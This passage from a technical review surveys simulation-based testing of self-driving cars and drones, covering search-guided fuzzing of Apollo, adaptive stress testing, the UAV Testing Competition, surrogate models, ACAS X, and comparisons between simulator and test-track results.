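In most comparisons, guided search finds more failures than random search. *LawBreaker* (2022), which uses traffic laws as its oracle, ran 420 guided and 420 random tests at a time on two versions of Apollo, an open-source ADS from the Chinese company Baidu. Guided fuzzing found more kinds of violation in both versions. The newer version broke more laws than the older one because it drove more aggressively. *SimADFuzz* (2024) reports 24 unique violations in three hours, against 14 for a random variant of the same tool. Learning from earlier tests can help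 further. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that a fuzzer that used a neural network to pick promising scenarios found 10% to 39% more unique traffic violations than the best alternative.

The bugs a fuzzer can find also depend on which parts of the scenario it can change and which failures it can detect. AV-Fuzzer, a widely used genetic search, moves two nearby vehicles and looks only for collisions between vehicles. *DriveFuzz* (2022) varies more of the scenario and also checks for collisions with people and objects, and for traffic offences such as running a red light. Its developers calculate that AV-Fuzzer would miss 26 of the 34 bugs that DriveFuzz found, however long it ran.

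### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely path to a failure. Researchers first used it on a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to cars. At each time step, a program chooses everything that would otherwise be random in the simulation, such as a pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. A probability model defines how unusual each choice is. Reinforcement learning then trains the program to choose the sequence with the highest total reward:

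- each step before the end: −log(1 + M)
- a drive that ends in a collision: 0
- a drive that ends without one: −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance in metres between car and pedestrian)

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the average. The penalty is 0 for an average action, 0.69 for an action one standard deviation away, and 1.39 for one three standard deviations away. The penalty for a drive that ends 3 m from the pedestrian is 13,000, compared with 11,000 for one that ends 1 m away, so the first unsuccessful attempts move closer to a collision. Once the program can cause collisions, it raises its reward by causing them with less unusual actions.

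Koren and colleagues tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. Its driving software was a standard formula for following traffic, which they had changed so that the car would stop for people in the road. They compared two methods of searching for failures, a tree search, which explores branching sequences of choices, and a trained neural network.

| Starting position | Tree search: simulator steps | Reward | Neural network: simulator steps | Reward |
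|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian close to the road | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian 2 m further back | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The network found collisions that were less unusual, and in far fewer steps, but its advantage is smaller than the table suggests. Koren and colleagues multiplied the average number of steps in a single tree search by 100, to reflect the effort needed to be confident in the result. Without that factor, the tree search needed 18,500 steps when the pedestrian started further back. Part of the difference in reward also came from tiny sensor errors that the tree search could not reduce to zero. Without those errors, its reward for the pedestrian close to the road would have been −71 instead of −131.

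"Most likely" is also only approximate. If the pedestrian's accelerations follow a normal distribution, two steps that are each one standard deviation from the average are more probable than one average step and one step two standard deviations away. But the first pair gets a reward of −1.39 and the second gets −1.10, so the less probable pair scores higher. The probability model is also crude, since the pedestrian in it on average keeps walking in a straight line even if a car is coming.

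In the trials with one pedestrian close to the road and those with two pedestrians, a pedestrian turned into the car's path, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian. Only the trials in which the pedestrian started further back revealed a problem with the car. Its software ignored people until they stepped into the road, which left too little time to brake, so the researchers suggested extending its field of attention beyond the kerb.

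In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) changed the reward to avoid such uninformative crashes. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe distances and proper reactions, and counted a crash only if the car had broken the rules beforehand. They then drew 1,000 action sequences from a program trained with each reward. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of crash, whereas with the new one it had behaved improperly before every crash, in most cases for more than a quarter of the drive. Whether the car is judged at fault still depends on the values used in the rules. The researchers assumed a reaction time of zero, which suited their simulated car but would be too strict for a real one.

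The same team also tried to stop the method from finding the same kind of failure repeatedly. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the original method found 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian walked up to a stopped car. Corso and colleagues then added a reward for paths that differed from those already found. Of the 25 failures found with this reward, four involved the leading car braking too little for a pedestrian, and six involved the second car coming too close to the first. A pedestrian still caused the other 15.

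Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that if the program is rewarded for likely actions without the distance term, it may learn to choose only ordinary actions and never find a failure. They instead use go-explore, which stores promising intermediate states and returns to them to explore further. It found failures that other reinforcement learning methods missed.

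### SafePlanner's faults in Apollo

In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) used the SORA-SVL simulator to test the planning software of Apollo 7.0. This system is far larger than the driving formula in the crossing experiments, which fits on one page. Apollo's planner sorts each moment of driving into one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping at a stop sign. The team extracted 80 possible transitions between scenes from the code and tested 30 of them, leaving out others mainly because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary detail. They combined the 30 transitions with up to 32 behaviours of one other vehicle, such as cutting in from the left while braking, to make 712 starting scenarios.

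A genetic search then changed the other vehicle's position, manoeuvre and speed. The fitness function combined the car's average distance from the other vehicle, its distance from the lane centre and the angle between its heading and the lane. The oracle checked for collisions, a car that stayed still too long and failed missions, such as a missed emergency stop.

In 20,635 tests, the search produced 520 hazardous behaviours. Kim and colleagues sorted them into 156 groups using Apollo's internal messages and traced these by hand to 15 distinct faults, 14 of them previously unknown. One fault stopped the car from changing lanes, so it missed its turn. The planner allowed a lane change only if the lane centres were less than 3.8 m apart, and the measured distance was 3.88 m. Another fault left the car permanently stopped at a stop sign. Apollo makes the car stop by placing a virtual wall in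 front of it, and only the stop-sign scene can remove this wall. If the software recalculated the route after the front of the car had crossed the line, it switched to lane following and the wall remained.

The team corrected four faults in settings or program conditions. The hazardous behaviour disappeared, and they saw no side effects in later tests. They did not correct the faults in path optimisation, where a change could break scenarios that already worked.

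SafePlanner and three simpler versions each ran for nine hours. Random testing found four distinct faults, 40% of SafePlanner's total, and nothing new after the third hour. Removing either the systematic choice of scenarios or the genetic search reduced the number of faults found by 30%. These figures imply that SafePlanner found ten faults, so the comparison rests on differences of only three to six.

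Results from Apollo may not apply to commercial robotaxis. Version 7.0 dates from 2021, and Kim and colleagues, who call it production-grade, tested it with only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction. The lane-change fault arose partly from a mismatch between the planner's settings and the simulator's map, which a company using its own maps might have noticed earlier. The 15 faults are therefore weak evidence of how many faults a commercial system has. The search method is easier to apply to commercial systems, because developers can connect their own software to the same kind of test bench and have better access to the code than outsiders do.

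### Many crashes of the same kind

A search that rewards closeness to a crash tends to keep finding the same weakness it found first. Chen and colleagues showed this on Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator, with two other vehicles on a straight road. They gave each method 1,600 simulated drives and repeated the experiment three times. One of the methods, AV-Fuzzer, caused 302 collisions on average, but they belonged to only five types.

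Their own method has two stages. The first searches for scenarios with as many conflicts as possible, where a conflict is two vehicles reaching the same place within 3 s of each other. To create new conflicts, it finds vehicles that arrive up to 15 s apart and speeds up or slows down the other vehicle to bring the arrivals closer together. The second stage takes the scenario with the most conflicts and tries to turn them into collisions, targeting either the one with the shortest conflict time or a random one. If both vehicles are in the same lane, it changes the other vehicle's speed only when that vehicle is in front, since a collision from behind would probably be the other driver's fault.

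| Method | Average collisions | Types of collision | Drives before the first collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage search | 310 | 11 | 12 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 302 | 5 | 13 |
| MOSAT, which combines several changes at once | 266 | 9 | 7 |
| Second stage only | 197 | 7 | Not given |
| Second stage only, with random changes | 123 | 4 | Not given |

The two-stage search and AV-Fuzzer found nearly the same total number of collisions, but the two-stage search found more than twice as many types. MOSAT would look best to a developer with time for only a few drives. The collision types describe how the vehicles moved, so two types may have the same cause in the software. For example, after examining the code and messages, Kim and colleagues traced their 156 groups to 15 faults.

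*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures automatically. The program turns each crash into a sequence of events, such as "cut-in, braking, collision", and counts how many events it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into another. A clustering algorithm then groups crashes whose sequences differ by only a few changes. About 200 unique failures for each system fell into about 12 groups.

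### Keeping the other drivers plausible

Dynasto's search also discourages unrealistic behaviour by other road users. If the program driving another vehicle is rewarded for every collision, it soon learns to swerve into the car under test, which reveals nothing about the car. Humeniuk and colleagues gave a large reward only for crashes in which the other vehicle had kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre, and penalised most other crashes. They then replayed the successful manoeuvres while a genetic algorithm varied the starting positions, lanes and speeds.

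They tested two trained driving policies in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator, with 4,000 drives per method and at least ten repetitions. Combining the trained road user with the search over starting conditions produced 60% to 70% more valid failures than the trained road user alone. The trained road user did better than a genetic search over fixed action sequences, which could not react to the car under test. An earlier method that rewarded all collisions equally found fewer valid failures than the genetic search.

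The significance of "valid" depends on the distance rule, which at equal speeds requires a gap of 5 m plus the distance the rear car covers in 0.2 s. At 90 km/h, a car may therefore cut in just 10 m ahead and then brake at 5 m/s², and a resulting crash still counts against the car under test. A machine that reacts within 0.2 s can avoid that crash, but the UNECE driver, who takes 1.15 s to start braking, would need a gap of about 15 m. The failures that Humeniuk and colleagues found are therefore ones a fast machine could have avoided, but a careful human might not have avoided all of them. The tested policies were also small networks trained for only 8,000 steps, so the numbers are more useful for comparing search methods than for judging self-driving cars.

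### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can supply starting points that a random generator would rarely produce. LeGEND, a tool that Chen and colleagues used for comparison, uses a language model to turn accident reports into functional scenarios, and then into logical scenarios with parameter ranges. A conventional search then looks for dangerous values within those ranges, using the simulator to test whether the car copes.

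On a full map of San Francisco, LeGEND needed 11 drives on average to cause its first collision, while the two-stage search, which started from random scenarios, needed 20. Over 1,600 drives, however, LeGEND caused 110 collisions of 11 types, while the two-stage search caused 178 of 13 types. Chen and colleagues do not claim that their two-stage search is superior, because LeGEND might do better with more varied accident reports. Accident reports also mostly describe human mistakes, so they are unlikely to include failures such as a car stopping forever at a stop sign because of a virtual wall.

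*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye et al., 2025) reviews 91 studies, found by April 2025, that used generative models to test driving systems. The studies use language models, models that combine images and text, and diffusion models, which turn random noise into images or traffic movements. Most use them to create, alter or reconstruct scenarios. The review lists 27 limitations, including poor outputs, heavy computing requirements and weak results on things that are rare in the training data. The last of these matters most for testing, because engineers often use generative models to produce rare situations. A generated description can also read well but be impossible to drive, such as a lane change on a one-lane road, so engineers have to check each scenario before they count a failure in it.

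### Simulators based on world models

In a conventional simulator, designers build the roads and vehicles as three-dimensional objects. A world model is instead a neural network that generates the next sensor data from the previous data and the car's latest action. If the car steers left, the next images show the view from further left, so the model can replace the conventional simulator in a closed-loop test.

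The US robotaxi company Waymo (2026) based its world model on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained the model further to produce lidar data. Engineers can control the simulation by choosing the car's driving actions, by changing the layout of roads, traffic lights and road users, or by giving written instructions, such as to change the scene to snow or night. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. The published examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a lorry blocking the road and an elephant.

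The action control lets engineers replay a recorded drive and ask what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of giving way. Simulators that reconstruct a scene from recordings have difficulty with this because they lack images of places the car didn't record. The world model generates the missing parts, which keeps the images consistent, but the generated street may not match the real one. Long scenes are also difficult because they require more computation and their images are more likely to deteriorate. Waymo says a more efficient version of the model can handle them.

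Waymo says its driving software has covered billions of miles in simulation, but it doesn't say how many of them used the new model. In its announcement, the company also doesn't report how many failures it found or measure how closely simulated drives match real ones. These figures matter more because Waymo expects the model to help it expand into more markets, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026).

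World models also complicate the test oracle. A conventional simulator stores the exact position of every pedestrian, so it can calculate whether the car hit one. A world model outputs images and distance readings, and other software may have to estimate the positions from them. Engineers who place a pedestrian through the layout control know where the pedestrian should be, but they still have to check that the model drew one there.

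### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The two-stage search caused a collision in 310 of 1,600 drives, or 19%. This does not mean that Apollo would crash in 19% of encounters on the road, because the search had chosen those drives for their danger. The failure rate in real traffic is the total probability of all the situations in which the car fails:

failure rate = Σ p(x), summed over every failing situation x

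A search finds some of the situations x in which a car crashes, but usually not their probabilities p(x). Suppose one car crashes in 300 tests, all variants of a double cut-in that happens once in 10 million encounters. Another car crashes in only three tests, all variants of a cut-in that happens once in 10,000 encounters. If each car always crashes in its own dangerous situation and never in any other, the second car will crash 1,000 times as often in traffic.

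Failure counts do not measure severity either. In the SafePlanner tests, 88 of the 520 hazardous behaviours were failures to complete a turn at a junction, and only two were collisions with a stopped vehicle, though most engineers would want to correct the fault behind those two first. In both collisions, Apollo detected the vehicle about 20 m ahead, with enough room to stop, but its path optimisation prioritised a comfortable ride over full braking.

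The same tool can produce very different counts in different experiments. AV-Fuzzer caused 302 collisions in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but SimADFuzz's developers reported that it found only three unique violations in six hours, compared with 35 for their own tool. The experiments used different driving systems and testing budgets, and Chen and colleagues counted every collision, while SimADFuzz's developers removed duplicates.

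A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. If 3,000 random drives from an accurate traffic model produce no crash, engineers can be 95% confident that the crash rate is below about one in 1,000 drives. Guided drives don't give such a limit, because the search may have missed the situations that cause crashes. Anthony Corso, in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), says that confidence grows the longer a search fails to find a weakness, but that a car in a city can always meet some "pathological situation" that causes a crash. He distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Of nine available tools that he and his colleagues reviewed, only one estimated probabilities. Engineers need a method such as importance sampling to turn search results into a rate.

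## Testing drones in simulated and real flight

Drone tests have to cover conditions that matter little for cars. A drone moves in three dimensions, and the wind carries it along. A drone that flies at 10 m/s through the air covers 1 km in 100 s on a calm day, but takes 500 s against a headwind of 8 m/s, which is a third of its flight time if the battery lasts 25 minutes. Both the battery and the onboard computer are limited by the weight the drone can carry. Near tall buildings or underground, the drone may lose its satellite signal and have to work out its position from cameras or lidar.

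A drone in trouble can hover only while its battery lasts, whereas a car can pull over and stop. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) describes one team's flights in the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for robots that search underground. One drone's position estimate drifted in a featureless corridor and corrupted its map. The faulty map left the drone trapped, and it hovered until its battery ran out and it had to land.

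*A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) recommends four stages of testing. The software first flies a simulated drone. It then runs on the real flight controller and onboard computer, still in simulated surroundings. Next, the complete drone flies in an enclosed space, and finally outdoors. According to the paper, many commercial developers skip the simulated stages because they lack time, money or equipment, so early faults show up in real flights, where they can cause a crash.

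### The UAV Testing Competition

The Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Testing Competition is a yearly contest for programs that generate drone tests. Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024) explain the rules of the first round in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*. The software under test is PX4-Avoidance, which detects obstacles with cameras and plans a way around them. It is part of PX4, an open-source autopilot widely used in industry. A test bench called Aerialist sets up the simulator, starts the PX4 software, flies the mission and extracts the flight log.

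Each competing program receives a mission without obstacles and places up to four boxes in it. The boxes must stand on the ground inside a set rectangle without overlapping, and must be taller than the drone's flight height. The drone must still be able to complete the mission safely, so a program may not build a wall across the route.

A flight counts as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 m of a box, even if it does not touch it. In 2024, each program could run 200 simulations per mission before submitting its tests. The organisers then picked 20 of its tests at random and simulated each one five times. A simulation earned 5 points if the drone came within 0.25 m of a box, 2 points for 0.25 to 1 m, 1 point for 1 to 1.5 m and nothing for larger distances. The score for each test was:

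test score = 10 × average points / (number of boxes² × flight time in minutes)

Suppose a test has two boxes and a four-minute flight, and the smallest distances in the five simulations are 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.7 m. The points are 5, 2, 2, 1 and 0, an average of 2, so the score is 20 / (4 × 4) = 1.25. With four boxes and the same distances, the score would be 0.31. The formula therefore favours simple layouts, which are also easier to build for a real flight. The organisers also lowered a program's total if several of its tests produced nearly identical flight paths.

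### Results from 2024 to 2026

In the first round, six new programs competed against Surrealist, an existing test generator. WOGAN-UAV, which uses a generative network, won with 53.69 points over six missions, ahead of TUMB, a tree search, with 52.00. Surrealist scored 9.67, and TAIiST, which uses a language model, came last with 5.81. All six new programs found dangerous flights in at least five of the six missions, so the software's weaknesses were not hard to find.

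The points are a less reliable guide to which program was best, because each submitted test beyond the 20 that the organisers simulated earned half the average score of those 20. TUMB submitted 151 tests for one mission, so about 77% of its score for that mission came from the 131 tests that the organisers never ran.

From 2025, each program selected its 20 best tests, and only those earned points. The limit on simulations also fell, to 100 per mission. In 2025, danger counted for 75% of the ranking and diversity for 25%. In 2026, danger counted for 50%, and the variety of obstacles and the variety of flight paths counted for 25% each.

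The number of entrants has stayed small. Teams chose between two software testing conferences, SBFT and ICST, which ranked their entries separately. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025* (Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues, 2025) reports only two new programs at SBFT that year. The organisers' dataset, *UAV Testing Competition 2026* (2026), covers four missions.

In *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026) recalculated the results for three missions that all the rounds shared. A test in this table counts as dangerous if the smallest distance, averaged over repeated simulations, was below 1.5 m.

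| Round | Full simulations allowed per mission | Leading entrant on the three missions | Evaluated tests that proved dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200 | WOGAN-UAV | 30 of 60 |
| 2025 | 100 | Pseudo-Random | 24 of 57 |
| 2026 | 100 | Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 |

The leading entrant did not always find the largest number of dangerous tests. In 2025, a program called PALM found 40 dangerous tests, but they earned few points and were similar to each other. In 2026, TLQD produced by far the most varied flight paths, but only 21 of its 60 tests were dangerous.

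Some tests don't count as dangerous because the same drone can take a different path through the same boxes each time. If the smallest distances in three simulations are 1.2, 1.4 and 2.2 m, the average is 1.6 m and the test does not count, although two of the three flights were dangerous. To account for this variation, *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025) simulated each of roughly 550 tests nine times, producing about 5,000 flight logs.

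### Fewer full simulations

A full simulation takes several minutes, so a program limited to 100 must choose its tests well. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes the program that won in 2025. It first tries each layout in a much simpler simulator that keeps the real planning software but leaves out the flight controller and most of the physics.

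At each step, the simple simulator draws the boxes from the drone's camera view, converts the picture into a cloud of points and passes it to the planner. The simulator then moves the drone in a straight line towards the next point on the planner's path, at up to 3 m/s, or more slowly if the drone has to turn sharply. Each step represents 100 ms of flight, but the planner takes about 8 ms to compute it. The simple simulator is about ten times faster than the full one. The full simulator then checks only the layouts that look dangerous.

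Shrinah and Eder do not report how many full simulations this saved, but an example shows the possible gain. Suppose a full simulation takes 5 minutes, a simple one takes 30 seconds, and one layout in ten is dangerous. Without the simple simulator, finding one dangerous layout takes ten full simulations on average, or 50 minutes. If the simple simulator flags every dangerous layout and an equal number of harmless ones, the same search takes ten simple simulations and two full ones, or 15 minutes.

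The choice of layouts also helped. The program places one long box across the route, off-centre, so that the drone goes around the nearer end. It places a second box close behind the first and at right angles to it. The planner tends to choose paths that point towards the goal, so the drone turns back early and follows an S-shaped path between the boxes.

The later method by Shrinah, Bennett and Eder replaces the simple simulator with a surrogate model, a small neural network that predicts the result of a full simulation. It takes ten numbers that describe two boxes and outputs the drone's smallest distance from either box. The team trained and checked it on 2,716 simulations of one straight reference flight.

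To use the network for other missions, the software describes each box by its position relative to one leg of the route. Suppose a leg starts at (10, 10) and runs in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a box has its centre at (26, 28). The box is then 16 m east and 18 m north of the start, and its relative position is:

distance along the leg = 16 × 0.6 + 18 × 0.8 = 24 m

distance to the right = 16 × 0.8 − 18 × 0.6 = 2 m

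The network receives the same position for any box 24 m along a leg and 2 m to its right, whichever way the leg points. The program generates many random layouts, keeps those with the smallest predicted distances, and then swaps some for others that add variety but still have a predicted distance below 1.5 m. Only the final selection goes to the full simulator.

Of 900 full simulations, 375 (42%) were dangerous, compared with 265 of the 2,716 random ones (10%). Finding one dangerous test therefore took an average of 2.4 full simulations instead of 10.2. But these figures leave out the 2,716 simulations used to build the network. If they are included, the method starts to save simulations only after about 350 dangerous tests (2,716 / 7.8), so the 375 that the team found were barely enough to save any. The comparison is also imperfect because the random tests used a different mission.

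Of the 60 tests that Shrinah and colleagues evaluated, 53 counted as dangerous under the competition's 2024 rules and 58 under the later ones. Their method would have ranked first in 2024 and 2025 and second in 2026, but they made these comparisons after the competition rounds, when the missions and scoring rules were already public.

The network was less accurate on missions other than its reference flight. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.50 m on the reference flight, 0.71 m on a mission with one leg through the obstacle area, and 1.35 m and 1.46 m on missions that crossed the area two and three times. The last two errors are almost as large as the 1.5 m threshold. The network takes only one leg into account, so it cannot predict that the drone will pass close to a box on another leg. The method produced the most varied obstacles of any 2026 program but some of the least varied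 flight paths, because many different layouts led to similar flights.

### Language models that build and analyse tests

Competition programs only place boxes, but a complete test also needs a mission, weather and an analysis of the flight log. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoSimTest, a system that divides this work among four language-model agents.

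A developer might ask for a test of a drone that searches for a missing person. The first agent consults a collection of 205 incident records from British accident investigators, NASA and Wikipedia, then describes a suitable scenario, such as a forest with fog, light rain and fallen branches, and lists what to measure. After a person checks the description, a second agent writes the simulator settings and a third writes the mission. A fourth analyses the logs and answers questions, such as which recorded values a strong wind might affect.

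Language models can produce invalid files, so a conventional program checks the format and limits such as a maximum altitude of 400 feet, and sends errors back to the agent. A scenario can pass these checks without being a useful test. For example, a drone flying at a permitted altitude could still hit a hillside.

Duvvuru and colleagues tried the system with PX4 and ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, and asked drone developers for feedback. They conclude that it reduces manual work and allows more varied tests. These benefits are different from finding more failures per simulation, which the competition measures and TAIiST did poorly at. Developers can also find combinations in incident records that they would not think of themselves. In one incident they describe, a drone was following a person on an electric scooter when a dog crossed their path. The drone started following the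 dog and hit a tree.

### Collision avoidance for airliners

Aviation engineers had already searched for rare failures in flight software. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe how they tested prototypes of TCAS's successor, ACAS X, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it. Their method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely path to a failure, in this case a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

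The search controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they had no instruction from ACAS X. A statistical model based on US radar data determined how likely each manoeuvre was. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Like other search results, these figures are not failure rates. The encounters also began in positions likely to lead to a near collision.

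Many of the failures depended on timing. The simulated pilots took 5 s to respond to a first instruction, and an aircraft climbing at 70 feet per second gains 350 feet in that time. Two aircraft could swap heights before either pilot responded, so an instruction to climb then moved the lower aircraft towards the higher one. Some failures involving three aircraft arose because ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and an instruction to keep the same vertical speed. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

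Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to search for encounters in which only one failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 flight sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS failed. In some of the 28, ACAS X warned the pilots later than TCAS did. Earlier warnings might have helped, but warning later is one reason ACAS X issues about half as many alerts as TCAS. A drone developer could use the same method as a regression test by comparing a new software version with the previous one.

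In ordinary simulation of almost six million encounters, the probability of a near collision was 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X. The search complemented these estimates by showing how the remaining failures happened, which Lee and colleagues say was important for certification. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS in September 2018.

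### Comparing simulation with flight

There is much less evidence on how closely drone simulations match real flights. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes one way to compare them, called Surrealist. It takes the log of a real flight and uses an evolutionary search to find simulated obstacles that reproduce the flight. It then varies those obstacles to make the flight harder.

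A simulation can match the real flight path and still be wrong. Shrinah and colleagues found that different boxes can produce very similar paths, so several layouts might fit the same log. If a gust pushed the real drone sideways, the search might move a simulated box to produce the same detour. Engineers can reduce this risk by measuring the real obstacles and the wind, then checking whether the simulation reproduces the path without adjustment.

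Comparing one simulated flight with one real flight isn't enough either, because both vary. Suppose a layout has probability p of causing a dangerous flight, and the simulator is perfect, so p is the same in both. The probability that one simulated and one real flight give the same verdict is:

p² + (1 − p)²

This is only 50% for p = 0.5 and 82% for p = 0.9. Engineers therefore need to fly each layout several times in both simulation and reality and compare how often the flights are dangerous.

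Timing is one likely cause of mismatch between simulated and real flight. If the delay between camera and rotors grows by half a second, a drone flying at 3 m/s travels an extra 1.5 m before it responds, which is the competition's entire safety distance. Testing with the real onboard computer can reveal such delays before the first flight. Enclosed flights add real aerodynamics and cameras, but space is limited. Jiang and colleagues describe a Chinese laboratory that tracks drones with 16 cameras in an area of 7 × 7 × 4 m, while the competition's obstacle area measures 70 × 40 m. An indoor laboratory also has no natural wind.

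Real flights also involve objects that the simulated tests leave out. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* reports that in the DARPA final, one of the team's drones hit a metal rod sticking out of a tunnel wall and another collided with a walking robot. The simulated competition has neither thin rods nor moving robots, so a program could do well in every round without producing a test that resembles either collision.

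### From PX4-Avoidance to commercial drones

The competition results come from one planner in a simplified world. The boxes are too tall to fly over, so the drone has to go around them and the tests hardly involve vertical movement. In 2024, Khatiri and colleagues said they hoped to add trees, buildings, wind and different lighting in later rounds. The S-shaped trap works because of how this planner chooses paths, and a drone with another planner might fly through it safely or stop in front of it. The number of dangerous tests therefore can't be used to estimate how often commercial drones, even those that use other parts of PX4, come too close to obstacles.

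The search methods are easier to transfer than the results, because developers can connect their own software to a simulator and run the same search for small distances. A surrogate model needs more care. Treating legs in different directions as equivalent works in still air, but a steady north wind slows a drone flying north and speeds up one flying south, so the network would need the wind as an input. It would also need new training data for a different planner, and perhaps after a major software update. Running 2,716 simulations at 5 minutes each would take one machine more than nine days.

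## Whether results from driving simulators hold on real cars

Researchers have compared simulated and real results for cars and drones, mostly in small experiments. These results can disagree in two ways. A false failure is a simulated crash that would not happen on the road, and it wastes engineers' time. A false pass is more dangerous because the real car fails in a situation it handled in the simulator.

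### Where simulation and reality differ

A mismatch in the sensor data, the car's dynamics, the behaviour of other road users or the timing can cause either kind of error.

| Source of mismatch | How it can hide a real failure | How it can create a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Clean simulated images make a pedestrian easy to detect | Simulated lidar returns too few points for the network to recognise a pedestrian |
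| Vehicle dynamics | The simulated tyres grip better than real ones | The simulated car turns more sharply than the real one and leaves its lane |
| Other road users | Simulated pedestrians never hesitate or turn back | A scripted driver never brakes to avoid a crash |
| Timing | The simulator pauses while the driving software computes | A slow link between simulator and software delays braking |

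Small errors in a simulator can change whether a test ends in a collision. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 12.1 m, while one that brakes at 6.5 m/s² needs 14.8 m. If the simulator assumes 8 m/s² but the real car achieves only 6.5 m/s², the simulated car stops before reaching a pedestrian 13 m ahead and the real car does not. Leaving a delay of 0.2 s out of the simulator has the same effect, because the car travels 2.8 m in that time.

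### From the simulator to the test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated simulated tests of Apollo 3.5 at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They first built a virtual copy of part of the site from lidar scans and photographs. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the hesitation lasted.

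A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre but its sides are only 0.95 m away, so an unsafe run was not always a near miss. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The team chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe, three safe but close to unsafe cases, and two clearly safe. They ran each case two to five times with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a motor-driven platform, for a total of 23 runs.

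| Result in the simulator | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track | Track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 | 15 |

Of the 8 cases that failed in simulation, 5 were also unsafe on the track (62.5%, first row), compared with 1 of the 15 that passed in simulation (6.7%, second row). An unsafe result was therefore about nine times as likely after a simulated failure as after a simulated pass, so the simulator picked out useful cases for track testing.

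The team deliberately took many simulated failures to the track, so these percentages do not show whether most dangerous cases pass or fail in simulation. Of all 1,294 cases, about 26 failed in the simulator and 1,268 passed. If the track percentages applied to all of them, about 16 of the simulated failures would also fail on the track (26 × 0.625), but so would about 85 of the simulated passes (1,268 × 0.067). Over 80% of the dangerous cases would then be ones that had passed in simulation.

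That estimate is probably too high, because the one false pass was a case the team chose because it was close to failure. None of the five runs of clearly safe cases was unsafe, but five runs can only rule out a failure rate above 45% at 95% confidence. The other percentages are also imprecise. Even if all the runs were independent, the 95% range would be 24% to 91% for real failures and 0.2% to 32% for false passes.

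The distances varied more than the verdicts suggest. In the false pass, the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian on the track, compared with 5.85 m in the simulator. Across five track runs of another case, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Part of this variation arose because somebody had to start the platform by hand after a countdown, as it could not start automatically when the car reached a set distance.

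To remove that source of error, Fremont and colleagues measured when and how the dummy had moved in four track runs, then simulated each run five more times with those values. The simulated paths still differed from the real ones. The Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two paths in position or time, was 5 to 11 (in metres or seconds) between simulation and track, compared with 1 to 4 between repeated simulations. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly.

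### The same tests in two simulators

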